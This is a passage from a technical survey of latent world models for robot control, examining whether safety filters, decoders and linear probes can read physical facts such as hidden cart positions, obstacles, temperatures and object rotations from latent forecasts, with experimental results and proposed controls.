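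An encoder can also lose the object that the actions move. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. One bounces around by itself, and the agent has to steer the other to a target without a collision. Distances between latents had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the free ball's movements and −0.0008 with the controlled ball's. SIGReg had prevented collapse, but planning failed. The test measured only distances, so a probe might still have found the controlled ball, but the planner uses those same distances. Training an extra network to recover the objects' positions from the latent substantially improved planning, but someone has to choose beforehand which objects to include.

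### Why no monitor can look inside a fibre

The set of world states that an encoder maps to the same latent is a *fibre*. In the two-coordinate example, the fibre of $y = 0.33$ contains every possible value of $x$. A monitor that reads only the latent and the proposed action has to give the same verdict for every state on a fibre, because it receives the same input for all of them. If one of those states is safe and another is not, the verdict is wrong for one of them, however large or well trained the monitor is. The same argument applies to decoders, probes and verbal readers, since they too compute their output from the latent.

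If the hidden coordinate influences the visible one, a monitor that remembers earlier latents can sometimes infer the hidden coordinate from how the visible one changes over time. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) proved in *Latent Safety Filters* that memory does not help when the hidden coordinate has no effect on the latents.

In one example, a cart balances a pole on a track 4 metres long. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed and drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on the pole and the force on the cart, so a predictor can forecast this latent perfectly. Two simulated runs began with the pole at the same angle. In the first, the cart started at rest in the middle of the track, and in the second, it started 1.5 metres off centre and moving. The latents and actions were identical at every moment, but the first cart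 left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left the other end after 1.8. Any monitor that saw only the latents and actions and raised the alarm in time for the second cart would also have raised it for the first, more than seven seconds before that cart left the track.

Some omissions are less serious. Mootz and colleagues measure them with the *fibre defect*, which is how far safety can drop between states that share a latent:

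$$D(z) = \sup_{x} \,\bigl(h(x_z) - h(x)\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is a safety score that is negative when the system is unsafe, $x_z$ is a reference state that the encoder maps to $z$, and $x$ ranges over all reachable states that the encoder maps to $z$. If the hidden part of the state decays on its own, the defect is finite, and a monitor can stay safe by leaving one margin for the defect and another for the predictor's error. For the encoder that captures only the pole, the defect is infinite, so no margin is large enough.

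They also trained small encoders that compress the cart-pole's four state variables into two numbers. Half of them had an extra training term that required the cart's position to be readable from the latent. On a scale where 1 is the centre of the track and 0 is its end, the extra term cut the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032. The predictor's error did not reflect this improvement, and on average it was slightly higher for the encoders with the smaller defect. After they subtracted both margins, the method could still classify some part of the track as safe for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term, but for none of the 29 usable encoders without it.

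These encoders worked from the true state, so the experiment provides little evidence about encoders that work from camera images. All but one of the 60 also kept the cart on the track. They differed in what someone could have known about their safety from the latent.

### A block that the planner's latent left out

Computing a fibre defect requires the true state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, replaced the defect with a measure that needs only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. They sort the recordings into cells of similar latents and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

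If a cell holds nine safe actions and one unsafe one, a filter that gives one answer per cell has to refuse all ten to stop the unsafe one. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while accepting no unsafe action in the data. It depends on cell size, so it is useful mainly for comparing latents sorted into cells in the same way.

The team tested this on a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. Motion sensors give the ball's position and velocity, but a block placed at random in the maze appears only in the camera image. A safety filter checks each action the planner proposes and brakes if it predicts contact with a wall or the block. The team built three versions of the filter: one on the planner's latent, one on the latent of a world model trained with safety labels as an additional target, and one on the latent of a separate encoder trained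 only on safety labels. They used conformal calibration to set all three to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

The test of whether the latents contained information about the block used 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, velocity and action, but the block is in a different place in each, so the action is safe in only one. A filter separates the pair if it refuses the action only in the scene where it is unsafe.

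| | Planner's latent | Safety labels added to training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions involving the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

On the planner's latent, the filter rejected both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. The two latents in a pair were typically about 1/80,000 as far apart as those of unrelated scenes. The block was in the images, but the encoder mapped both scenes to practically the same latent.

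Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder cut these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters had fewer wall contacts (1% or less), largely because they stopped the ball in more than 60% of the runs where it could have reached the goal.

The calibration guarantee held for all three filters, but the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15% of the unsafe actions that involved the block. The guarantee covers only the average error rate, and most unsafe actions involved walls. Only a breakdown by type of danger will show whether a filter misses one type far more often than its overall error rate suggests.

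The team had trained the planner's latent with the action-reconstruction method of Toso and colleagues. Pushing the ball doesn't move the block, so training the encoder to reconstruct the pushes did little to make it record where the block was. One would expect this from Pendharkar's experiment, though the setting here is somewhat more realistic.

It is less clear why adding safety labels to the world model's training changed so little, even though extra targets worked well in the cart-pole and two-ball experiments. The maze experiment used only one weighting of the label term, so a stronger term might do better. It was also limited to one training run with that term and a single environment. A separate encoder still has the practical advantage of leaving the planner and its world model unchanged. It reads the camera image directly, so it can recover information the first encoder dropped,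 but not information missing from the image.

### Hot wax and hidden rice

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) examines what happens when the camera doesn't capture the information that safety depends on. In the first experiment, a Franka arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera shows melting but not temperature. The filter failed to prevent overheating in 85% of 20 trials with that camera alone, and in none when an infrared camera was added.

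The world model in this experiment was a version of DreamerV3. Training it to reconstruct images protects against the encoder dropping visible details but can't add a temperature that the image doesn't contain.

In a simulated version, a vehicle starts in a hot zone, and the ordinary camera shows burn damage only after the vehicle leaves. The filter trained on camera images learned to keep the vehicle inside the zone, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. With infrared images, the filter learned to drive the vehicle out in time.

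Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*, because the observations don't reveal whether the system is safe now. In a *prediction gap*, the model can recognise a failure once it happens but can't foresee it. To create one, they had the arm pour from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera can show spilled rice, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains any. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action chunks (short sequences of movements) that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake for only one chunk.

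Their diagnostic for estimation gaps asks how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the observation, $H(Y)$, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They estimate a lower bound on it with a linear probe that reads the encoded observation and outputs a probability of failure:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\text{cross-entropy of the probe}}{H(Y)}$$

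Cross-entropy is the average penalty for assigning a low probability to what happened. The ratio is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it determines safety completely.

| Observation | Wax: information ratio | Wax: probe accuracy | Rice: information ratio | Rice: probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Added sensor (infrared or touch) | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
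| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

The ordinary camera's 87% accuracy in the wax task is misleading, because most of the recorded moments were safe and a probe can score well by nearly always answering "safe". The information ratio reveals this weakness, but a low ratio can't tell us whether the sensor missed the fact, the encoder dropped it, or the latent holds it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

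In the rice task, the ordinary camera scores 0.962 because the diagnostic covers only the present. Finding gaps in prediction requires a separate test, in which the model forecasts 16 steps ahead and a classifier judges whether the forecast contains a spill. On average, the camera-only model and the one with touch looked almost equally good on this test. But when the classifier's verdicts on their forecasts differed, the verdict for the camera-only model was right about a quarter of the time.

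For the wax, the team kept the ordinary camera as the only input but trained the model to reconstruct infrared images too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't detect how hot the wax was, and its information ratio of 0.15 was no better than before. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how to recognize when the danger is close, so it lifted earlier than the filter with infrared input and at more variable temperatures.

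For the rice, they kept the model unchanged and recalibrated the threshold at which the filter intervenes. They used 50 recorded spills to set it so that the filter should let through about 12% of the pours that would cause a spill. The resulting threshold was a 2% predicted chance of a spill for the camera-only filter and 24% for the filter with touch. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter let through 14% of the pours. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% and the camera-only filter 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter intervene more readily, but it still treated full and empty bottles almost the same.

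## Can a decoder turn a latent forecast into pictures people can judge?

A *decoder*, a network that turns latents into images, could show an operator whether the cup in a forecast is standing or lying on its side. But both the forecast and the decoder contribute to the picture, so the operator needs to know which of them the cup came from.

### Adding a decoder to a finished model

V-JEPA 2 has no decoder of its own, so Assran and colleagues trained one afterwards:

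1. They froze the encoder, so that training the decoder couldn't change the latents.
2. They encoded short clips from the Droid robot recordings and gave the decoder the latent of one frame at a time. From each latent it produced an image of 256 by 256 pixels.
3. They compared this image with the original frame and adjusted the decoder to reduce the squared difference between the pixels. Training took 150,000 steps of 1,024 frames each.
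4. They applied the finished decoder to the forecasts of V-JEPA 2-AC, with no further training.

The recipe needs recorded images but no labels, and it leaves the world model as it was.

To test the decoder, they used a recording of a robot arm moving a cup in their lab and compared three strips of pictures. The first strip showed the camera frames. The second showed *reconstructions*, which are real frames passed through the encoder and then the decoder. The third showed decoded forecasts from a rollout that started at the first frame and used the robot's real actions. The reconstructions kept the parts of the scene that matter for control but blurred the background, which the team attributed partly to the decoder's low capacity. In the decoded forecasts, the arm moved correctly and the shelf stayed in place, but by the last frame the cup was slightly too low.

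The model also forecast the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. In the decoded pictures, the cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed put when it was open. This decoder always produces the same picture from the same latent, so the two sets of pictures can differ only because the forecasts differ. That is good evidence that the forecasts respond to the gripper. It is slightly weaker evidence about the cup, because a closed gripper next to a cup is usually holding it, and a decoder trained on robot footage could place the cup partly based on the gripper's position.

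Step 4 is the risky one because the decoder was trained only on the encoder's latents, while forecasts come from a different network, whose latents can be far from the encoder's. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to get up a hill. They plotted two latent paths for one successful drive, one made by encoding every observation and the other by encoding only the first observation and rolling the model forward with the same actions. The paths separated, and the rollout seemed to occupy a completely different region of the latent space. They saw this repeatedly in different experiments.

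That plot didn't involve a decoder, but one trained on the encoded path would have had no training on the forecast path. A JEPA is trained to make its forecasts match encoded latents and MuZero is not, so the mismatch should start out smaller in a JEPA, though it will probably still grow along a rollout.

### Blurred averages and sharp samples

The training error in step 3 determines what a decoder does when a latent fits more than one picture. Suppose that among the training frames with a certain latent, the cup is upright in 70% and toppled in 30%. Take a pixel that is white (1) if the cup has toppled and black (0) otherwise. If the decoder gives this pixel the brightness $g$, its expected squared error is

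$$0.3\,(1-g)^2 + 0.7\,g^2,$$

which is smallest at $g = 0.3$. The best picture by this measure is a fairly solid upright cup with a faint toppled one laid over it. In general, the ideal squared-error decoder outputs the average of all the training images that share the latent, $D(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$.

An operator may well notice a ghost at 30% brightness. But if only 2% of the frames show a toppled cup, its ghost has 2% brightness and is practically invisible. So an operator can spot common ambiguities from the blur but will tend to miss rare ones, including most accidents.

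A *diffusion decoder* starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the latent as a guide. Different starting noise leads to a different picture. A well-trained diffusion decoder would draw an upright cup about 70 times in 100 and a toppled cup about 30 times, and every picture would be sharp. The decoder fills in anything the latent doesn't specify with whatever was common in its training images, so it can add made-up versions of details that the encoder dropped.

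In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021), Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent built the representation-conditional diffusion model (RCDM), a diffusion decoder for inspecting latents. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to generate images from latents of 2,048 numbers. To interpret the results, they compared several samples generated from the same latent and treated only the features that stayed constant as information contained in the latent.

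Applying the rule showed that the latents contained the animal's pose and size, the background's colours, and whether the photo was grey, since the samples kept all of these. One might not expect this from the training objective, because the image networks under study were trained to treat cropped, recoloured and greyscale copies of a photo as equivalent. The output of the *projector*, a small extra network that researchers attach for training and usually throw away, contained much less of this information, and samples drawn from it varied a lot.

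The I-JEPA paper later used an RCDM to visualize its predictor's outputs for the hidden part of a photo. The samples showed the same object part and pose, such as the back of a bird, but varied in fine detail and background. The paper trained the RCDM on the predictor's own averaged outputs, which avoids the mismatch in step 4.

I see two ways for the rule to mislead an operator. First, a small set of samples can miss an unlikely outcome, and Bordes and colleagues typically show only a handful per latent. With seven samples, an outcome that has a 2% chance per sample is missing from all of them 87% of the time ($0.98^7$). It takes about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Second, an aspect can stay constant across samples because the training images never varied in it. If every cup in the robot's recordings is upright, every sample will show an upright cup, whatever the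 latent contains.

### Encoding the picture again

Bordes and colleagues also checked whether RCDM's pictures match the latents behind them. They fed each sample back through the encoder and searched 50,000 ImageNet photos for the closest latents. If the decoder is faithful, the photo that supplied the original latent should rank first. For Dino, a self-supervised network, that photo's average rank was 1.00. For a network trained on class labels it was 5.65, probably because such a network gives photos of the same class nearly identical latents, so a tiny error changes which photo is closest.

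This re-encoding test detects a picture that contradicts the latent, but not a wrong picture from the latent's fibre, because every picture in a fibre has the same latent. It also can't detect a wrong forecast. In the cup example, the predictor forecasts (3, 3), an upright cup, but the push will topple the cup, giving (3, 0). The decoder draws an upright cup and the encoder turns the drawing back into (3, 3), so the drawing passes the test.

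Fifty thousand unrelated photos are also easy decoys to rule out. Two frames of the same table, one with the cup upright and one with it toppled, may have latents far closer to each other than to those of any other photo. A version of the test for robots would need decoys from the same scene.

In another experiment, Bordes and colleagues found that the decoder can fail even when the latents are good. They encoded colour-coded maps of street scenes, which look nothing like ImageNet photos, and RCDM reconstructed them badly. The encoder might have lost the content, since it had also been trained only on ImageNet. To check, they kept the encoder and trained a new RCDM on street maps. The new RCDM reproduced the maps almost exactly, so the latents had contained the information. An operator with only the original decoder would have wrongly blamed the encoder.

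### A decoder worth reading and a blurred one

Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, trained decoders for two of LeWorldModel's simulated tasks, Two-Room and Push-T. LePlanner is a network that replaces the usual search. It proposes a plan and revises it three times using the latent forecasts. This takes 20 forecasts, compared with 45,000 for the cross-entropy method, which is few enough that a person could look at a decoded picture of each one.

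To find out how far to trust each decoder, they compared its squared error with the squared error from using the average training image for every latent.

| Decoder | Test images | Squared error | Error of the average image | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | Held-out episodes | 0.000006 | 0.0019 | 324 times |
| Push-T | Held-out frames | 0.00068 | 0.0048 | 7.1 times |
| Push-T | 256 fresh frames | 0.0013 | 0.0047 | 3.7 times |

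Both Push-T rows are for the same task, and their results probably differ because the first split put near-identical neighbouring frames on both sides. Bansal and colleagues rely on the lower figure. They consider this decoder good enough to locate the block and the pusher, but they do not treat its blur as evidence about the world model.

The average image also has a small error. It contains no clear dot or block, but most of its pixels are nearly right because the background hardly changes. A score for the whole image can therefore be excellent even when the one object that matters is missing.

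Like Assran and colleagues, they compared camera frames, reconstructions and decoded forecasts. They attribute any difference between a camera frame and its reconstruction to the decoder alone, and any further difference in the forecast to the world model. Both claims are a little too strong. A reconstruction can also differ from the frame because the encoder dropped information, and a decoded forecast can look wrong because the decoder makes errors on latents unlike those it was trained on, even if it reconstructs real frames perfectly.

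In one Two-Room episode, the reconstructions matched the camera frames throughout, so the decoder was probably reliable. The forecast was accurate for the first block of actions, with a latent error of 0.101, but the error then jumped to 1.85 or more. The later blocks were incomplete, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. The decoded forecast showed the dot stuck at the dividing wall, when it had actually gone through the doorway.

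The paper explains even this clear picture in two different ways. The caption says the dot stops at the wall when it should have passed, while the discussion attributes the error to the predictor crossing walls when it shouldn't.

### Good pictures and failed control

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added a second predictor to a frozen LeWorldModel to help it plan further ahead. The new predictor takes a compact code for a series of actions and forecasts the latent at the end of the series. A planner searches over these codes and passes the first forecast to the original LeWorldModel as a subgoal.

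A decoder was trained to check whether the forecasts still contained usable visual information. On a similarity score where 1 means identical images, pictures decoded from true future latents scored 0.991 and those decoded from forecasts scored 0.983. The squared error was about 2.4 times as large for the forecasts, but the block and pusher were recognisable in both sets of pictures.

The two-level system still performed worse at control than the plain LeWorldModel. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, it succeeded in 38.7% of episodes, compared with 52.7% for LeWorldModel. Replacing the forecast subgoals with latents of real future frames raised the two-level system's success rate to 73.3%. The low-level controller could evidently follow good subgoals, so the problem was the forecast subgoals.

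Part of the explanation is that the decoding scores came from recorded actions, while the planner chose its own. The error of the first forecast was 0.347 for the planner's choices, against 0.081 for recorded actions. The planner's subgoals decoded into blurry pictures in which the block had no definite position. Here the decoder gave a useful warning once the team applied it to the forecasts the system was using. Restricting the search to action codes close to those in the training data made the pictures sharper and raised success to 48.7%.

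The decoder's training may also have made the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Caselli and colleagues trained it on both forecasts and encoded latents, with the true future frame as the target in each case. This reduces the mismatch in step 4, but it also teaches the decoder to correct the predictor's errors. If the forecasts always put the block slightly too far left, the decoder can learn to draw it further right. The operator then sees the block in the correct place, while the planner works with the uncorrected latent.

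### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, decoded MuZero's latents in small-board Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. They trained the decoder together with MuZero instead of adding it afterwards, so training put some pressure on the latents to be decodable. Playing strength stayed roughly the same.

For positions like those from the end of training, the decoded stones were accurate and the outlines in the Atari games mostly matched. For positions from the earliest training games, which the finished model rarely meets, blurry stones appeared in the wrong places, and bricks, ghosts and balls were smudged or missing. The pictures also got worse as the model looked further ahead. Board positions stayed clear for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. The Atari pictures got worse sooner, especially the small moving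 objects. Training had covered rollouts of only five steps.

MuZero's search also considers impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after someone has won. The states that follow these moves decoded into blurry boards, so blur can be a sign that the model is in a state unlike those it saw in training. But blur is a poor guide to whether the model's decision is sound. In Gomoku, for example, MuZero's estimate of who had won stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

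Breakout gives a stronger reason for caution. The decoded pictures left out the ball even in familiar positions, although a player must track the ball to do well. The ball covers few pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the decoder's squared error. Guei and colleagues also varied the weight given to the decoder's error in training. The Breakout pictures were mostly wrong at low weights and much better at high ones, but the game scores showed no clear trend, and the best score, 384, came from the lowest weight. Picture quality therefore did not indicate how well the model played.

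### What a plausible picture is worth

The argument for decoders is that a forecast that decodes into a plausible picture is probably right. The strength of this argument depends on how often wrong forecasts also decode into plausible pictures. Suppose 80% of a model's forecasts are right, and 95% of the right ones decode into plausible pictures. If 20% of the wrong ones do too, a plausible picture raises the probability that the forecast is right from 80% to 95%. If 90% of the wrong ones do, the probability rises only to 81%.

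Nobody in these studies measured that second rate, but there is reason to expect it to be high. A decoder is trained throughout to produce ordinary scenes. In Two-Room, the most accurate decoder produced a sharp, believable picture of the dot at the wall, which didn't happen. Without the camera frames for comparison, a viewer would have had no reason to doubt it.

A decoder may even produce a clear picture from a forecast that makes no sense. A predictor trained on squared error tends towards the average of the possible next latents. If the cup's next latent is equally likely to be (3, 3), upright, or (3, 0), toppled, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is (3, 1.5), which may not be the latent of any real frame. When Bordes and colleagues blended the latents of two photos, RCDM produced clean, interpretable images with features of both. A diffusion decoder could likewise turn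 an averaged forecast into a sharp picture of a third outcome, and drawing more samples wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem.

Missing detail is also hard to interpret. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) lists details that other teams' decoders failed to recover from latents trained without reconstruction, including background texture, the arrangement of foreground objects when the background is static, and the gripper's orientation in LeWorldModel's long rollouts. Losing the gripper's orientation is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether the gripper will tip a cup.

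Their own model keeps a reconstruction objective, and its decoder also receives an earlier camera frame. The frame improves the pictures but makes them weaker evidence about the forecast, because a cup visible in that frame can appear in the decoded future even if the forecast contains no cup.

An implausible picture is therefore often more informative than a plausible one, provided the decoder is known to draw that kind of scene well. Blur would have been a reason to stop in Two-Room, but in Push-T it came only from the decoder.

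### Controls that would strengthen the evidence

Several inexpensive controls help to separate the forecast's contribution from the decoder's.

| Control | What it can expose | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Show reconstructions of real frames next to decoded forecasts | Faults that don't come from the predictor | Assran and colleagues; Bansal and colleagues; Guei and colleagues |
| Compare the decoder with the average image on new episodes | A decoder too weak to read | Bansal and colleagues |
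| Change one action and decode both forecasts | Pictures that ignore the forecast | Assran and colleagues |
| Draw several samples from one latent | Details the latent doesn't settle | Bordes and colleagues, on real images |
| Encode the picture again | Pictures that contradict the latent | Bordes and colleagues, on real images |
| Retrain the decoder on unfamiliar scenes | Misreadings of good latents | Bordes and colleagues |
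| Decode states known to be impossible | Whether the pictures degrade when the model is lost | Guei and colleagues |
| Choose the examples before looking at them | Flattering selections | Bansal and colleagues, for Two-Room |

None of these teams ran all of these checks. Reconstructing the real outcome is possible only after the action, so beforehand this check can only test the decoder on past recordings. Re-encoding the decoded picture doesn't require the outcome, so a robot could do it for every forecast it decodes. A large gap between the re-encoded picture and the forecast would mean that either the decoder rendered the forecast incorrectly or no ordinary image has such a latent. In both cases the operator shouldn't rely on the picture.

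All of these controls test networks rather than the people who view the pictures. The teams in the table judged the pictures themselves or computed image scores, and they didn't measure whether a viewer who sees only a decoded forecast can tell a good forecast from a bad one. Scardecchia and Yang came closer by having a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judge from generated videos whether a robot had completed its task. Their changes to the latents and the decoder raised the correlation between these verdicts and real-world results by up to 0.45. This shows that better pictures can lead to better verdicts, at least for a model trained to reconstruct images.

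A test with people would be simple to run on recorded data. One group would see decoded forecasts, some from runs that failed, and say whether to stop the robot. A second group would see only the starting frame and the planned movement. The second group is needed because viewers who know that most pushes end well could score highly by approving everything.

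## Can probes read physical facts out of a latent forecast?

A probe outputs a single fact, such as how far a cup is from the edge of the table, while a decoder has to draw the whole scene. A probe is usually much smaller than a decoder, so it has less capacity to add content that isn't in the forecast, but someone has to choose the fact beforehand and supply examples with the right answers.

### Fitting a probe

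The simplest probes are linear. They compute a fact $\hat y$ as a weighted sum of the latent's numbers plus a constant:

$$\hat y = Wz + b$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the error on labelled examples, while the encoder stays frozen. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the cup has toppled, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability.

Take the robot with two-number latents again, and suppose someone measures the cup's distance from the left edge of the table in three frames.

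| Frame | Latent | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame | (1, 1) | 7 cm |
| Another frame | (2, 1) | 17 cm |
| Goal photograph | (4, 2) | 32 cm |

Only $W = (10, -5)$ and $b = 2$ fit all three. The forecast for the forward push was (3, 3), which the probe maps to 30 − 15 + 2 = 17 cm. The latent encoded after the push was (3, 2), which the probe maps to 22 cm. The forecast error, which had no unit before, is 5 cm.

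Three unknowns can nearly always be chosen to fit three examples exactly, so this perfect fit proves nothing. The same problem arises with real models. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) averaged the latent of each clip over space and time, which left 1,024 numbers per clip in the smallest version of V-JEPA 2, and one of their datasets had only 392 clips. A linear probe with more weights than clips can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so only its score on new clips is informative.

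### What a good score has to survive

The test clips must differ substantially from the training clips. Near-identical neighbouring frames can inflate a probe's score if they appear in both sets, as probably happened with the Push-T decoder. Joseph and colleagues used five-fold grouped cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, kept related clips in the same part, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four.

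To get a baseline, researchers shuffle the labels at random, retrain the same probe and measure how well it does when the labels have no real relationship to the latent states. *WorldModelLens*, a toolkit that Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) present in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, repeats this many times to estimate how often chance alone would match the real score.

Neither control catches a probe that infers the physical fact from something correlated with it. If every ball in the dataset has to stay in the frame, a ball that starts at the left edge is probably moving right. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), a study of language models that take video latents as input, warns that a probe can infer the direction of motion from the starting position alone. The probe would still score well on new clips from the same dataset, because they share this regularity, and its score would drop only on clips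 where balls can leave the frame.

A large nonlinear probe could find a cup even in raw pixels, so its success is weak evidence of how a latent is organised. A linear probe's success is better evidence because the probe does so little computing itself. An overseer may not care, since a correct reading is useful however the probe gets it. But bigger probes need more labels, and they make scores hard to compare. When Assran and colleagues replaced a one-layer probe on V-JEPA 2 with a four-layer one, average accuracy on their video and image tests rose by 1.0 to 1.4 points with no change to the encoder.

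### Motion and impossible events in video encoders

Joseph and colleagues (ICML 2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, an encoder that learns by filling in missing pixels. One test paired an ordinary clip with a matched impossible one, in which an object vanishes, changes shape or reverses its path. The two clips differ only at the single frame where the violation happens, so colour and texture don't reveal which clip is impossible.

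In all three tested sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy jumped from about 50% (chance) to 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not reliably show one. In clips of a single rolling ball, probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from about the same depth as the jump, where the R² for direction reached 0.97.

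Probes did much worse on busier scenes. In CLEVRER, a set of simulated clips of several objects moving and colliding, linear probes for the velocity of individual objects reached an R² of about 0.35 at best. Averaging a latent over the whole frame mixes the objects together, which may explain part of the drop. Everyday scenes such as a kitchen table also contain several objects, so they resemble CLEVRER more than they resemble a single ball on an empty floor.

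The scores also peaked in the middle of the encoder and declined towards its output. This is a problem for oversight because V-JEPA 2's predictor forecasts that output. An overseer can probe the middle layers for the present frame, but only the predicted output for future frames. Joseph and colleagues trained a separate predictor on each layer of the encoder, and the middle layers gave the best results on a test of surprise at impossible events. Forecasting a middle layer might therefore make forecasts easier to probe, though nobody has shown that the planner would still work.

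### Positions, angles and speeds in LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes on the latents of LeWorldModel and of DINO-WM. The table gives the correlation between each probe's predictions and the true values for some of the facts they tested.

| Fact | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, nonlinear | DINO-WM, linear | DINO-WM, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: block position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
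| Push-T: block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Cube task: cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Cube task: gripper's horizontal rotation | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.828 | 0.917 |
| Cube task: joint velocity | 0.095 | 0.386 | 0.763 | 0.852 |
| Cube task: cube's horizontal rotation | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.304 |

Probes recover positions almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's latents but can barely recover the gripper's rotation. The images do show the rotation, since DINO-WM's latents for the same task contain it. The decoded rollouts also lost the gripper's orientation, and this agreement between two different methods is decent evidence that LeWorldModel's encoder dropped it.

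The encoder is harder to blame for the low scores in the bottom rows. A cube with identical faces looks the same after a quarter turn, so no picture can show its exact rotation, and all the encoders that Maes and colleagues tested did badly on it. LeWorldModel's encoder and DINOv2 both take one frame at a time, and one frame doesn't show speed, so DINO-WM's 0.852 for velocity is surprising. The score may arise because the scripted robot in the recordings tends to move at the same speed whenever it is in the same pose. If so, the probe will fail when the arm moves unusually fast.

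A probe's readings can also correlate well with the truth and still contain errors that an operator would care about. The linear probe for the gripper's rotation in DINO-WM has a correlation of 0.828 but a mean squared error of 3.3. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1, judging by the rows where the probes found almost nothing. The readings rise and fall with the truth but have the wrong scale or a constant offset. They might be accurate enough to rank two plans, but not to decide whether the gripper will clear the cup.

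Good probe scores don't guarantee good planning either. LeWorldModel planned worse than its rivals in Two-Room, yet a linear probe recovered the dot's position from its latent with a correlation of 0.996. The probe did equally well on PLDM, a similar model that planned better. Maes and colleagues conclude that the latent was not the problem. They suspect the predictor or the planning procedure, which a probe on encoded frames doesn't test.

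### Turning latents into a small code

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, tried to read V-JEPA 2 without deciding beforehand which fact to look for. The method learns a codebook of eight reference vectors and replaces each latent vector with the number of the nearest one:

$$s = \arg\min_k \|z - e_k\|$$

Here $e_k$ is the $k$-th reference vector and $s$ is the resulting code. Fitting the codebook requires no labels, and the encoder stays frozen. Liu then compared how often each code appeared in pairs of action categories from real videos, chosen to contrast in grasp angle, object shape or motion timing. The code counts differed by more than expected from chance in all three comparisons (chi-squared test, $p < 10^{-4}$).

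The differences were small. Each code carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the category. Deciding between two categories takes at most 1 bit, so each code supplied about 4–12% of the maximum. This is a fairer figure than Liu's 1.2–3.9%, which uses the 3-bit maximum for eight codes. If the two categories are equally likely, a code carrying 0.117 bits could identify the right one at most about 70% of the time. A clip produces many codes, which together may identify the category more accurately.

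Liu argues that any pattern in the codes must come from V-JEPA 2, because the codebook has no labels to learn from. That seems right, but it doesn't show which property of the video caused the pattern. Liu uses the action categories only as stand-ins for physical properties, and two categories can differ in background as well as in grasp angle. The codes also have no meaning of their own, so finding out what code 5 stands for requires looking at labelled examples, as with any other probe.

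### Readable but unused

A predictor may not use everything that a probe can read from the current latent. For example, a probe might correctly show that a cup is full, while the predictor forecasts the same dry table for full and empty cups. An operator who sees the probe's output might then wrongly assume that the forecast takes the full cup into account.

*V-JEPA-LM* shows that a network can fail to use information in the latents it receives, although the network in this case is a language model, not a predictor. The paper identifies 24 directions in the latent space that carry an object's speed. A language model trained with counterfactual examples answered questions about new combinations of speeds with 98.9% accuracy, and deleting the 24 directions cut this to 65.7%. A second language model, trained without those examples, was at chance with or without the directions because it had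 not learned to use the speed information in the latents.

Deleting a direction is simple arithmetic. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the probe's weights, the edited latent is

$$z' = z - (u \cdot z)\,u.$$

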